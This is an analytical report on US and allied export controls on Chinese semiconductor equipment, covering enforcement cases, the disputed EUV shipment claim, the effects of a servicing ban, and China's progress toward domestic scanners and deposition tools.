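The House Select Committee on the CCP calls a company "restricted" if it, or a known parent, is on any of three American lists: the Entity List, a Treasury list that bars American investment, or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Only the Entity List directly limits exports. Five restricted companies were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of each of the five toolmakers from 2022 to 2024. They are SMIC's Beijing company, YMTC, and three newer chipmakers called SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn. The committee didn't investigate illegal conduct or accuse any toolmaker of it.

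China was able to buy the equipment partly because American officials approved many of the sales. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 110, refused 22 and returned 32 without a decision. The other 32 were still pending. A second toolmaker applied for 66 licences over a similar period, and BIS approved 39 and refused five. The committee thinks the approved machines were very likely for older nodes, where BIS's policy towards SMIC was more lenient.

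Newer companies also bought equipment before the United States listed them. SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn joined the Entity List only in December 2024. Lam's sales to companies that were restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $3.7 billion in 2024, while its sales to companies already restricted at the time fell by about $900 million. The committee suggests that Lam may have shifted business from the restricted companies to substitutes that were not yet listed. Alternatively, new fabs may simply have needed etching machines, which Lam sells. Either way, the Entity List lags fab construction by a year or more.

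Ownership creates a similar gap. CXMT has a sister company in Beijing that is not restricted, and all five toolmakers supply it. The rule that would extend Entity List restrictions to majority-owned companies is suspended until January 2027, and it wouldn't necessarily cover sister companies.

Other equipment went to fabs that said they made mature chips, which let them buy most ordinary machines without a licence. Suppliers and officials had to rely on the buyer's account and whatever else they could learn about the plant.

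The Dutch and Japanese companies didn't have to follow most of the American rules. In 2024 the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to companies that were restricted at the time, while Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. The American total for 2024 is more certain than the trend. According to the committee's main text, American sales fell by 56% from 2022 to 2024, but a footnote describes them as roughly steady, with growth of 16%. Sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled over the same period, then fell somewhat in the first months of 2025.

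### The penalty for Applied Materials

The largest enforcement case over chipmaking equipment concerns Applied Materials and SMIC. On 11 February 2026 BIS announced that Applied and its Korean subsidiary would pay about $252.5 million, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026). The penalty, which BIS (2026) called the second-highest it had ever imposed, is twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum.

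The case involved ion implanters, not deposition tools. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* lists 56 violations. In 54 of them, equipment worth $118.5 million went from the Korean subsidiary to SMIC without a licence between March 2021 and June 2022. The other two were attempts, each involving equipment worth $3.9 million. News reports of 56 illegal shipments are therefore slightly wrong.

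The implanters fell under 3B991, the broad class of ordinary chipmaking equipment. Applied could have sold them to an unlisted mature fab without a licence, and had sold them to SMIC that way before September 2020. That month BIS sent Applied a letter requiring licences for SMIC, and in December it put SMIC on the Entity List. Applied requested licences to ship directly from the United States, but it worried that delays or refusals would send the business to foreign competitors, so it supplied SMIC from Korea in the meantime. BIS considered the machines American goods even though the Korean subsidiary had completed them.

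As part of its settlement, Applied agreed to several audits and to yearly statements about its compliance. The employees responsible have left the company. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed related investigations without taking action, according to TrendForce.

The $126 million of equipment in the case is small compared with the legal trade. SMIC bought 180 Applied tools for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020. Most of them didn't need a licence, and many are still in use in its fabs. Stricter enforcement against sales of this kind would make suppliers more careful, but it couldn't reduce Chinese purchases much while most of the trade remained legal.

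### Did an EUV machine reach China?

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's leaders he was concerned that one of its EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied it, stating that it "has never shipped an EUV machine to China" or any component "specially designed" for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*).

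ASML has told American officials that it has produced 340 EUV machines and knows where each one is. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* describes an internal presentation that lists 314 machines in operation and 26 retired, none in China. The one that SMIC ordered is still in the Netherlands. The machines stay in contact with ASML over a network, so the company would notice if one disconnected. Each weighs 180 tonnes, travels on several aircraft, and needs ASML staff to take it apart and reinstall it.

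The United States has published no evidence for the claim. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reported that ASML had repeatedly asked for evidence and received none. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said on 2 July that his government was not investigating. People briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" but "not unfounded". Senior American officials told Bloomberg that ASML had exported equipment used to transport EUV machines, but declined to show evidence because it was sensitive.

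China is very unlikely to have a complete EUV machine, and The Economist reported that many industry experts agree. Some believe that related parts might have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other companies. ASML's statement wouldn't rule that out, since it covers only ASML's own shipments of parts designed for EUV. Other experts suspect that Washington's real complaint is about DUV machines and the service on them, most of which ASML can legally sell.

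### What the engineers do

An immersion scanner drifts out of adjustment as it runs and needs maintenance about every six months. Its lenses age under the laser, parts that slide or touch water wear, and the stages that carry the wafers slowly lose accuracy. During maintenance, ASML's engineers measure and correct for these changes, replace worn modules in the laser and the water system, and install new software. They then check that the scanner's layers still line up with those from the fab's other machines. The fab's own technicians handle smaller faults and daily checks.

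Deposition tools need maintenance more often than lithography machines, but the work is less specialised. Technicians clean the chamber, replace worn heaters, seals and pumps, and run test wafers to check the film before production restarts. Applied's engineers help with difficult faults, upgrades and process settings. A fab with trained staff can do much of the routine work itself if it can get the parts.

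ASML has been upgrading its repair centre in Beijing, one of seven it highlighted in its 2024 annual report. Some parts come from the United States and need American licences. In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied several times for licences naming SwaySure, SiEn and its own Chinese repair subsidiaries as users. BIS had approved none of these when the House Select Committee on the CCP reviewed them. ASML can still supply most parts from the Netherlands, so the delay has probably limited its service to SwaySure and SiEn without ending it.

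IO+ reports that the usual estimate of ASML's service revenue in China is $1–1.5 billion a year. That averages roughly $0.7–1.1 million for each of the 1,400 machines, though an immersion scanner surely costs much more to maintain than an i-line one.

### After the American engineers left

In October 2022, American toolmakers withdrew their staff from advanced Chinese fabs, including YMTC's plant in Wuhan. This began the closest thing to a test of how those fabs would run without foreign engineers. ASML kept its American employees away at first, but its other engineers could continue working. BIS put YMTC on the Entity List that December.

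YMTC was especially vulnerable to losing American service, because NAND makers rely most on deposition and etching, where American companies are strongest. Four years later, YMTC ranks third in the world in NAND, by Counterpoint's estimate. This suggests that American service was not essential in the short term, since otherwise YMTC's output should have collapsed. SMIC, whose advanced lines also lost American service, has since introduced two denser generations of chips.

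This is good evidence that a Chinese fab can run American deposition and etching tools for years without their makers' engineers. It is weaker evidence of how well the tools run, because neither YMTC nor SMIC publishes its yields, and output can grow even as the cost of each chip rises. The fabs also lost only part of their support. Tokyo Electron and ASML could still service their own machines, BIS could license some American work, and Chinese toolmakers could replace some of the American machines. There is little evidence here about whether the fabs could run scanners without outside help, because both companies kept their scanner supplier.

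### How soon output would fall

IO+ writes that yields in Chinese fabs would degrade within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining its machines, but gives no source or calculation. The figure is at least consistent with the six-month service interval. If a fab spreads its maintenance evenly over the year, half its immersion scanners would be overdue three months after a ban and all of them after six. After 12 to 18 months, each scanner would have missed two or three services. Yields would hold up longer in fabs with stocks of spare parts, though a machine could fail sooner if its laser or lens broke and the fab had no replacement.

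A 1 nm drift would use up more than a quarter of the overlay error that a 7 nm process tolerates, so it would matter a great deal to SMIC's advanced lines but much less to a fab that prints 28 nm chips.

The loss might be gradual or sudden, depending on how much alignment worsens. Suppose an advanced chip needs 40 immersion exposures and currently has a yield of 40%. If poorer alignment ruined another 0.5% of chips at each exposure, the yield would fall to about 33%. If it ruined another 2%, the yield would fall to about 18%, and each working chip would cost more than twice as much. The fab could slow the decline in yield by correcting each wafer more carefully, but it would then process fewer wafers.

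Advanced lines are the most sensitive to poor maintenance but also the easiest to protect. Even on unfavourable assumptions, about four immersion scanners could make the exposures needed for Huawei's 2026 AI processor target, though a working line needs more machines than that. China could give those lines its best technicians and spare parts, including parts taken from other scanners. Mature and memory fabs, which own most of the machines, would then bear much of the early loss of capacity. A servicing ban meant to limit AI chips could thus reduce the supply of ordinary chips first.

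### Repairing the machines or copying them

Opponents of a ban argue that Chinese companies would take over the work. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran cited by the Hindustan Times, expects the scanners to pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make its own scanners. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and extract their data. Critics in IO+ warn that Chinese chipmakers would dismantle, modify and copy the machines they have.

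The first part of this is credible. ASML's Chinese engineers already know the machines and would need new jobs if the company stopped serving the market. The American Enterprise Institute also cites reports that Chinese engineers have modified older scanners on their own. A fab that opens a machine risks losing official service, but that risk disappears once the service has ended. China has more than 300 immersion scanners and could spare a few for study.

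Copying a scanner is much harder than repairing one. An engineer who takes one apart can learn how its stages, sensors and water system fit together, and could use the machine's records to help work out how ASML corrects its errors. But the engineer can't learn how to make a Zeiss lens by measuring a finished one. ASML itself has no other lens supplier, and has told investors that without Zeiss it would effectively be unable to do business. Replacement parts pose a smaller version of the same problem, because a technician can replace a worn laser module only if somebody can make another.

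The two predictions therefore concern different periods and can both be right. For the first year or two, Chinese engineers could probably keep most mature fabs running, though more slowly, while yields on the most advanced lines fell. After that, the outcome would depend on whether Chinese suppliers could make the parts that wear out. YMTC's experience suggests that they or others would manage this for many deposition and etching parts, but there is no comparable evidence for lenses, lasers or precision stages.

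A ban on servicing would also remove foreign engineers who can see what the machines are doing. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants servicing in advanced Chinese fabs to require an American licence, but it would let officials grant one where the work protects "the integrity of the underlying export-controlled item", such as some lithography machines.

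## Can either country replace these machines with its own?

China can already replace many foreign deposition tools at mature nodes, but it can't yet build immersion scanners in useful numbers. American fabs can buy most of their deposition tools from American companies, but no American company sells a scanner for volume chip production. China does have several scanner projects, at very different stages.

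### Chinese dry scanners

A prototype scanner shows only that a design works. A fab then has to qualify the machine by printing real products on it for months with acceptable yield, speed and uptime. Volume supply comes later, when the toolmaker can build dozens of matching machines a year and keep them running. News reports often treat a prototype as if it were volume supply.

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, has gone furthest, but only with older types of scanner, dry i-line and 248 nm machines. In November 2026 it claimed that several of them had run for long periods at leading Chinese logic and memory makers, processing more than 10 million wafers with uptime above 92%, according to Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*. Global Times is a state newspaper and SMEE was promoting a product, but the numbers are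 modest enough to be plausible. One ASML machine running at 4,000 wafers a day would match the 10 million in about seven years, if that figure counts every pass through a scanner. SMEE claims to equal foreign rivals only in image quality, and says its overlay and speed are still catching up.

In December 2025 SMEE won a government order worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for a 248 nm scanner with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. ASML's comparable machines have the same resolution but a tighter overlay of 6 to 7.5 nm. The difference matters little for the coarse layers that such machines print, so a Chinese fab could use SMEE's scanner for some of them.

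SMEE also sells a dry 193 nm scanner, the SSA600, for chips of about 90 nm. In 2023 it announced an immersion model for 28 nm, the SSA/800, but no fab has put one to use, and state media deleted a report of its success soon after publishing it. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explains that such claims are common because Chinese companies and local governments use good news to compete for Beijing's money and attention. Officials in Hangzhou, for example, announced a lithography machine that draws lines 8 nm wide with a beam of electrons. But the beam has to trace the pattern point by point, which is far too slow for mass production.

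### The immersion scanners from Shanghai

In late July 2026 The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion scanners and planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, which two state-owned shareholders founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital. Reuters' source said it had absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. ASML's shares fell by about 10% in two days.

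SMIC began testing a Chinese immersion scanner, code-named Mount Everest, around September 2025. Yuliangsheng built it, and SMIC hoped to use it on production lines from 2027, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three machines for testing by the end of 2025, though the company hasn't confirmed this.

Reports differ on whether Aishengna has delivered any scanners. The Information's sources expected deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT later in 2026. On 30 July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the company had already delivered its first five machines and fabs had begun validating them. On either account, the scanners have not yet passed qualification. Aishengna has published no figures for overlay or speed.

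The scanner reportedly prints 28 nm-class patterns in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. Any lens with a numerical aperture of 1.35 can provide that resolution, so whether SMIC could use the scanner for 7 nm chips depends mainly on overlay. The Financial Times compared the Yuliangsheng machine with ASML's NXT:1950i, whose overlay error between two machines was above 4 nm, more than double that of the NXT:2000i. ASML's limit for a scanner at the 7 nm node is 2.5 nm. If the comparison holds for Aishengna's scanner, it would suit a 28 nm line much better than a 7 nm one.

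Planned output is also small. Five machines would be about 4% of the 131 immersion scanners that ASML shipped in 2025, and 20 would be about 15%. The NXT:1950i handled 175 wafers an hour, compared with 275 to 330 for ASML's current models, so 20 Chinese machines of that speed would match the output of 11 to 13 new ones. TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) puts China's imports of DUV systems in 2025 at 95. That figure probably covers only immersion scanners, because ASML alone sent China about 245 lithography systems of all kinds in 2024. Aishengna's planned output for 2027 would then replace roughly an eighth of a year's imported capacity.

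Analysts at JPMorgan similarly wrote in July that producing a handful of immersion tools is different from producing tools fit for high-volume manufacturing, which depends on yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of runs. A few scanners could still be important if they were accurate enough, since Huawei's AI processors need little scanner time. But those processors are advanced logic chips, for which a new scanner's poor overlay would do the most damage.

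### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that Chinese scientists had completed a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen early that year. The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip, according to Asia Times. According to a version of the Reuters report on SemiWiki, the builders used parts from older ASML machines that they found on second-hand markets. This fits the suspicion that EUV parts have reached China even though no complete ASML EUV machine has.

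Besides producing EUV light, the machine has to steer it with mirrors polished to a fraction of a nanometre, because the light doesn't pass through glass. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* reports that Chinese suppliers have struggled to match Zeiss in such optics.

China's EUV light sources are still too weak for commercial chipmaking. Tom's Hardware reports that a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts of EUV output, while ASML's production sources deliver about 600. At 100 watts, delivering the same exposure dose would take about six times as long. A second team, led by Lin Nan, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into usable EUV light, below the roughly 5.5% a commercial source would need.

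The Chinese government wants working chips from the EUV machine by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. ASML's history suggests that even 2030 is ambitious for volume production. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and chipmakers didn't sell chips made with EUV until 2019. China starts with the knowledge that the method works, former ASML engineers, and machine parts to study. But it has to develop, mostly by itself, the optics and light sources that ASML got from specialist partners.

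| Chinese machine | Chips it suits | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SMEE dry scanners, i-line and 248 nm | Coarse layers; chips of about 110 nm and older | In production at several fabs, in small numbers |
| SMEE SSA600, dry 193 nm | About 90 nm | On sale |
| Aishengna immersion scanner | 28 nm in one exposure | First machines for testing in fabs |
| Shenzhen EUV machine | Advanced nodes, in principle | Prototype; no reported working chips |

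### Naura, Piotech and AMEC

Chinese toolmakers have advanced much faster in deposition, where a fab can try a new machine on one film at a time without ordering new masks. The table gives their share of the world market in 2024, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University that tracks it with revenue data from TechInsights.

| Type of deposition | American firms | Chinese firms | Chinese gain since 2019 |
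|---|---|---|---|
| PVD | 86% | just over 10% | 9 points |
| CVD | 78% | 7% | 6 points |
| ALD | not given | under 1% | none |
| All deposition | 61% | 7% | about 5 points |

Chinese toolmakers' share of all deposition tools rose by another 2.4 percentage points in 2025, to 9.8%, according to Dohmen and Feldgoise's CSET update, *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026). Their share of lithography tools was 0.2%.

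Naura, of Beijing, has the widest product range of the three main companies. It makes PVD machines for metal films and hard masks, CVD tools, and furnaces, and accounts for all of China's growth in PVD. Applied Materials is hardest to replace in PVD, so Naura's rise there matters even though its share is only 10%. Bernstein's analysts estimate that Naura took 65% of Chinese suppliers' deposition sales in 2025.

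Piotech, based in Shenyang, specialises in plasma-enhanced CVD machines for insulating films and hard masks. It gained nearly all of its CVD market share in 2023 and 2024. When it went public in 2022, it told investors that fabs used its machines in production at 14 nm and above and were testing them at 10 nm and below. Its 2025 revenue was roughly 13 times its 2020 revenue, according to Tom's Hardware.

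AMEC, based in Shanghai, mainly makes etching machines. It entered the CVD market in 2024 with machines that deposit films such as tungsten. Its share of Chinese suppliers' deposition sales rose from 1% to 3% in 2025, according to Bernstein.

Together the three companies cover most of the films that a 28 nm fab needs. They are weak in ALD, which advanced logic and multi-patterning both need. HK01's *韓國半導體設備商在華營收跌逾40% 中企設備自給率升破五成* reports that Jusung Engineering, a South Korean maker of ALD machines, saw its revenue in China fall 42% in 2025. An analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities blamed this partly on a pause in CXMT's spending. He thought Chinese firms would struggle to replace Jusung's ALD machines soon, but that the gap was narrowing.

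Naura's progress in etching gives some idea of how quickly these companies can move to newer nodes. By December 2025 it had deployed etching tools at 14 nm and was testing them on SMIC's 7 nm line, according to Reuters' *China Imposes 50% Local Sourcing Rule for Chipmakers* (2025).

The growth has not been very profitable. Nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue in the first half of 2026, by between 13.9% and 49.1%, but most did not improve their gross margins (Hsiao 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, attributes this to local companies undercutting one another. In March 2026 the heads of Naura and YMTC and a co-founder of SMIC described the Chinese tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak" and called for mergers.

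Some praise of the sector is also overstated. Tom's Hardware ranks Naura fifth in the world by 2025 sales, ahead of KLA, but it also reports that Naura's revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was 27 billion yuan, or a little under $4 billion. KLA's revenue was about $12 billion in its fiscal year to June 2025.

### How much of a Chinese fab is Chinese?

Estimates of Chinese suppliers' share of China's chipmaking-tool market in 2025 range from 23% to 35%, mainly because some measure spending rather than the number of machines. According to a Bernstein estimate reported in the Hindustan Times, local suppliers' share of sales rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) puts their share of installed tools at about 35% in 2025 and 25% in 2024. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) cites the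 Chinese research firm Jiwei's figures of 23% of spending and 35% of machines.

If the two Jiwei figures describe the same purchases, the average Chinese machine cost about 55% as much as the average foreign one. Much of that difference comes from the types of machine bought, because the foreign total includes ASML's expensive scanners. The 35% must refer to tools installed during the year, although Tom's Hardware applies it to all equipment in use. Fabs keep machines for decades, so the share of all machines in use could hardly rise by ten points in a year.

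The lower figure agrees with CSET's data. China bought about 37% of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2025. If Chinese suppliers won 23% of that and sold little abroad, they would have had about 8% of the world market. CSET puts their share at 9.8% in deposition, 10.2% in etching and cleaning, 12.6% in polishing, and almost nothing in lithography.

Lithography figures need the most careful reading. Tom's Hardware puts the domestic share of Chinese fabs' lithography purchases in 2025 at 18%. If this were a share of spending, Chinese firms would hold around 6% of the world lithography market, thirty times CSET's figure. The 18% is presumably a share of machines bought, and most of the Chinese ones are for old nodes or chip packaging. State-linked buyers placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, but these totaled only about 850 million yuan ($121 million),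 enough to buy about two of ASML's immersion scanners.

Chinese memory makers use a larger share of domestic equipment than the average Chinese chipmaker. HK01 reports that domestic tools make up 40–50% of the equipment on CXMT's existing lines and over half in YMTC's third Wuhan fab. YMTC lost access to American servicing and new American machines in 2022, which gave it a strong reason to switch.

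Customs data can exaggerate the drop in China's purchases of American tools. China recorded only about $2 billion of chip tools shipped directly from the United States in 2025, down by more than a third from 2024. But Applied Materials and Lam Research build many machines in Singapore and Malaysia, and a Nikkei Asia analysis on KrASIA describes China's purchases of American tools through Southeast Asia. Applied now earns a quarter of its revenue in China, which would be about $7 billion a year at its 2025 sales.

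### The unpublished 50% rule

Chinese officials also limit what fabs may buy. Three people told Reuters in late 2025 that a chipmaker seeking approval to build or expand a plant had to prove, through its procurement tenders, that at least half of its equipment would be Chinese. Officials typically reject plans that fall short, though they relax the rule for scarce tools and advanced production lines. They prefer a much higher share, and one source said they eventually want plants to use only Chinese equipment. The government has not published the rule.

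The rule helps Chinese toolmakers get their machines tested on working production lines, which money alone can't do. Engineers improve a new machine by seeing how it fails in production, but the failures ruin wafers, so each chipmaker would rather let a competitor do the testing. Once every applicant needs Chinese machines, each has a reason to help make them work. Because applicants have to buy these machines, the toolmakers' rising market share since 2025 doesn't prove that their machines are as good as foreign ones.

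A requirement measured in spending would also be hard to meet without Chinese scanners. Lithography accounts for nearly a quarter of equipment spending worldwide, so a fab that bought all its scanners abroad would have to spend about two-thirds of the rest of its equipment budget on Chinese machines to reach 50%.

### Foreign parts in Chinese machines

Chinese-made machines can still depend on foreign suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that Aishengna imports many critical components for its immersion scanners from Japan, and that delays there have held its 2026 output to about five scanners. Japan could restrict exports of those parts, so a scanner meant to protect China from export controls remains vulnerable to them.

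SMEE claims that more than 90% of the key components in its scanners for wafer production are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The remaining components could include the hardest ones to make, so the percentage is a poor measure of technical difficulty. The claim also covers SMEE's dry machines, which need less precise lenses and stages than immersion scanners.

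Light sources are another weakness. Cymer and Gigaphoton make nearly all the lasers in the world's DUV scanners. Beijing RSLaser has developed Chinese ones, but a production laser has to fire billions of pulses at a steady energy and wavelength, and outsiders have little evidence of how long the Chinese lasers last. Chinese suppliers also hold under 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion scanners need, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Even with Chinese scanners, a fab would still need photoresist from Japan.

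Chinese deposition and etching tools rely on foreign parts too. The plasma in these machines needs a radio-frequency power generator that responds within microseconds as conditions in the chamber change. Two American companies, MKS and Advanced Energy, are the leading suppliers. American rules require a licence to sell listed parts to Chinese toolmakers, so Naura and AMEC have had to find local replacements.

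Chinese companies have made their own replacements for some parts. An electrostatic chuck holds the wafer flat with static electricity and controls its temperature, and its ceramic surface wears out. After Lam Research could no longer service its machines at some Chinese fabs, Naura developed replacement chucks for those machines, according to Reuters. Reuters' sources didn't say how the chucks perform.

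### American alternatives to ASML

American companies dominated lithography in the 1970s. Perkin-Elmer, of Connecticut, sold the leading projection machines, and GCA, of Massachusetts, introduced the first commercial stepper, the forerunner of the scanner. Nikon and Canon overtook them in the 1980s. In 2001, ASML bought the last large American maker, Silicon Valley Group, including its factory in Wilton, Connecticut. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* notes that only ASML, Canon and Nikon can build production lithography machines today.

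American start-ups are trying to change this, but the best-funded ones aren't building a replacement for the DUV scanner. xLight, of California, is developing a new light source for EUV machines. The source would accelerate electrons and send them through a row of magnets, which makes them emit EUV light. One source could supply several scanners. In December 2025 the Commerce Department signed a preliminary agreement to invest up to $150 million in the company. If xLight succeeds, American fabs would depend less on ASML's light source but would still need ASML's scanners.

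Substrate, a San Francisco company, raised $100 million in 2025 to print chips with X-rays from a small particle accelerator, and has said it wants to run its own fabs. X-rays have a shorter wavelength than EUV light, so in principle they can print finer lines. IBM and others worked on X-ray lithography for years but gave it up, partly because the masks were too hard to make. Substrate has shown images of fine patterns but no independent measurements of overlay, speed or yield, so it is at an earlier stage than Aishengna.

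Multibeam, of Santa Clara, sells machines that write patterns with many electron beams at once. They save the cost of masks on small orders but are much slower than scanners. Canon's nanoimprint machine, which stamps a pattern into the resist, is based on technology from Molecular Imprints, a Texan company that Canon bought in 2014.

None of these would help an American fab that lost access to DUV scanners in the next few years. The fab would have to turn to Nikon, just as a Chinese one would. But the Dutch and Japanese governments are American allies and have no plans to cut American fabs off, so the United States has accepted its dependence on foreign scanners, while China is spending billions to end its own.

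American fabs are in a far stronger position in deposition. American companies hold 61% of the world market, according to CSET, and Applied and Lam sell tools for nearly every type of film. A fab limited to American suppliers would be hurt most by losing ASM International's single-wafer ALD tools and the batch furnaces from Kokusai and Tokyo Electron. Applied and Lam also sell ALD machines, so the fab would still have a supplier, but it would have to accept new recipes and perhaps a poorer film.

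### Chinese parts and tools in the United States

American machines contain Chinese parts, though nobody publishes a full count. Chinese workshops make metal chambers, frames and other components for foreign toolmakers at low prices. According to press reports in November 2024, Applied and Lam had told suppliers to replace some Chinese components and to avoid Chinese investors. Other companies could make most of these parts, so losing the Chinese suppliers would raise costs and cause delays but would not usually stop production.

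Dependence on rare earth metals is more serious. The motors that move a scanner's wafer stage need strong magnets, and China refines most of the rare earths used in those magnets. In October 2025 Beijing announced a rule requiring case-by-case approval for exports of rare earths used to make logic chips at 14 nm and below, memory with 256 or more layers, or the equipment for either. Beijing copied the American method of controlling goods by their end use. China suspended the rule under that autumn's truce, but it could bring the rule back as easily as Washington could revive its affiliates rule.

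Few American fabs use Chinese machines. The CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American fabs, limits how far recipients can expand in China but doesn't forbid them to install Chinese tools. Members of both parties have since proposed the Chip EQUIP Act, which would stop subsidised plants from buying equipment from Chinese-controlled companies.

Such a ban would be hard to write because some suppliers have ties to both countries. Mattson Technology, a Californian company, is the leading supplier of machines that strip photoresist with plasma, and Beijing E-Town, a state investment company, has owned it since 2016. CSET counts Mattson's sales as Chinese, so China and Japan tie for the largest share of that small market, at 35% each. ACM Research is also Californian but has Chinese subsidiaries on the Entity List. Intel tested some of ACM's tools in 2025, according to press reports. American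 fabs could replace both companies' machines with Japanese, Korean or other American ones.

### Do export controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center in the Netherlands, told Sterling that "U.S. export controls successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography". Chinese fabs used to prefer proven American machines, so Chinese toolmakers had few customers to learn from. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC and others "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until the 2023 restrictions left them with no choice.

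If that account is right, Chinese market share should rise faster after a control is imposed, and fastest in the tools the control covers. The table lists CSET's figures alongside the main controls.

| Tool | Main control | Chinese firms' world share |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Advanced-fab rule, October 2022 | 1.5% in 2022, almost 11% in 2023 |
| Deposition | Advanced-fab rule, 2022, and listed tools, 2023 and 2024 | 2% in 2019, 7% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 |
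| Ion implanters | New class of controls, December 2024 | Fell from 2019 to 2024, rose 2.8 points in 2025 |
| Lithography | EUV, 2019; immersion, 2023 and 2024 | 0.2% in 2025 |
| Testers for simple chips | No broad control | About 45% in 2019, 69% in 2024 |

Polishing tools and ion implanters fit the argument that American controls help Chinese toolmakers win customers. Chinese firms can also take a market without that help where the technology is easier, as they have with testers. Lithography is the clearest counterexample. It has faced the strictest controls for the longest time, yet Chinese suppliers have barely gained any of the market because they lack the necessary lenses, which controls can't provide.

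Growth in the Chinese market explains part of the rise in Chinese toolmakers' world share of deposition equipment. China bought about 22% of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2019 and 42% in 2024, so their world share would have nearly doubled even if their share at home had stayed the same. Dividing their world share by China's share of purchases gives a rough domestic share of about 9% in 2019, 17% in 2024 and 27% in 2025, assuming that they sell almost nothing abroad. Chinese fabs were switching to local deposition tools before 2025, but more slowly than the world figures suggest, and the switch sped up sharply in 2025.

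Two possible reasons for that jump are the December 2024 controls and Beijing's 50% rule, which applies even to tools that foreign companies may still sell. Worldwide equipment shortages also pushed Chinese buyers towards local suppliers, according to 이. These causes overlap, because Beijing has strengthened its policy partly in response to Washington's.

China's campaign to build its own chipmaking equipment predates the export controls. CSIS traces the lithography effort to a 2006 national science plan, and the state's Big Fund began investing in the chip industry in 2014. USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, found that Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, had mixed results in chips. It also found that China tended to miss its targets in markets where a few strong foreign companies held the key know-how. Export controls have since removed some of those companies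 from the competition. The Big Fund's latest phase, with 344 billion yuan ($49 billion), began in 2024, after the first broad controls.

### What the patents show

The best-designed study of the question, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* by Liu, Liu and colleagues, examines a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. Officials first chose 77 categories and then dropped 18, so the study compares Chinese firms that imported restricted goods with firms that imported goods from the dropped categories. The restricted firms raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patenting by 41.3%, and employed 30.4% more active inventors. This is good evidence that controls can make firms try harder to invent. But most of the goods were simpler than a lithography scanner, and patents are a better measure of effort than of working products.

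Studies disagree about how the Entity List affects innovation at the Chinese companies placed on it. Zhang et al. (2025) compared companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that being added to the Entity List raised both patent applications and research spending. Other economists, using international patent data, found that companies on the list produced fewer and weaker patents, mainly because they lost American research partners. Companies with a large stock of patents suffered less. Both effects may be real, since a company can file more patents at home while losing the collaborations behind its best ones. According to *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), Chinese patent applications in the United States fell by 9% to 40% relative to Chinese applications to the European Patent Office and the World Intellectual Property Organization.

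Raw patent counts are weaker evidence. The law firm Mathys & Squire counted 46,591 Chinese semiconductor patent applications in 2023–24, up 42% in a year, while applications in the United States rose 9%, according to 3DTested. The firm attributes the increase in China to export restrictions, but it had no comparison group, and Chinese subsidies reward patenting with or without the restrictions.

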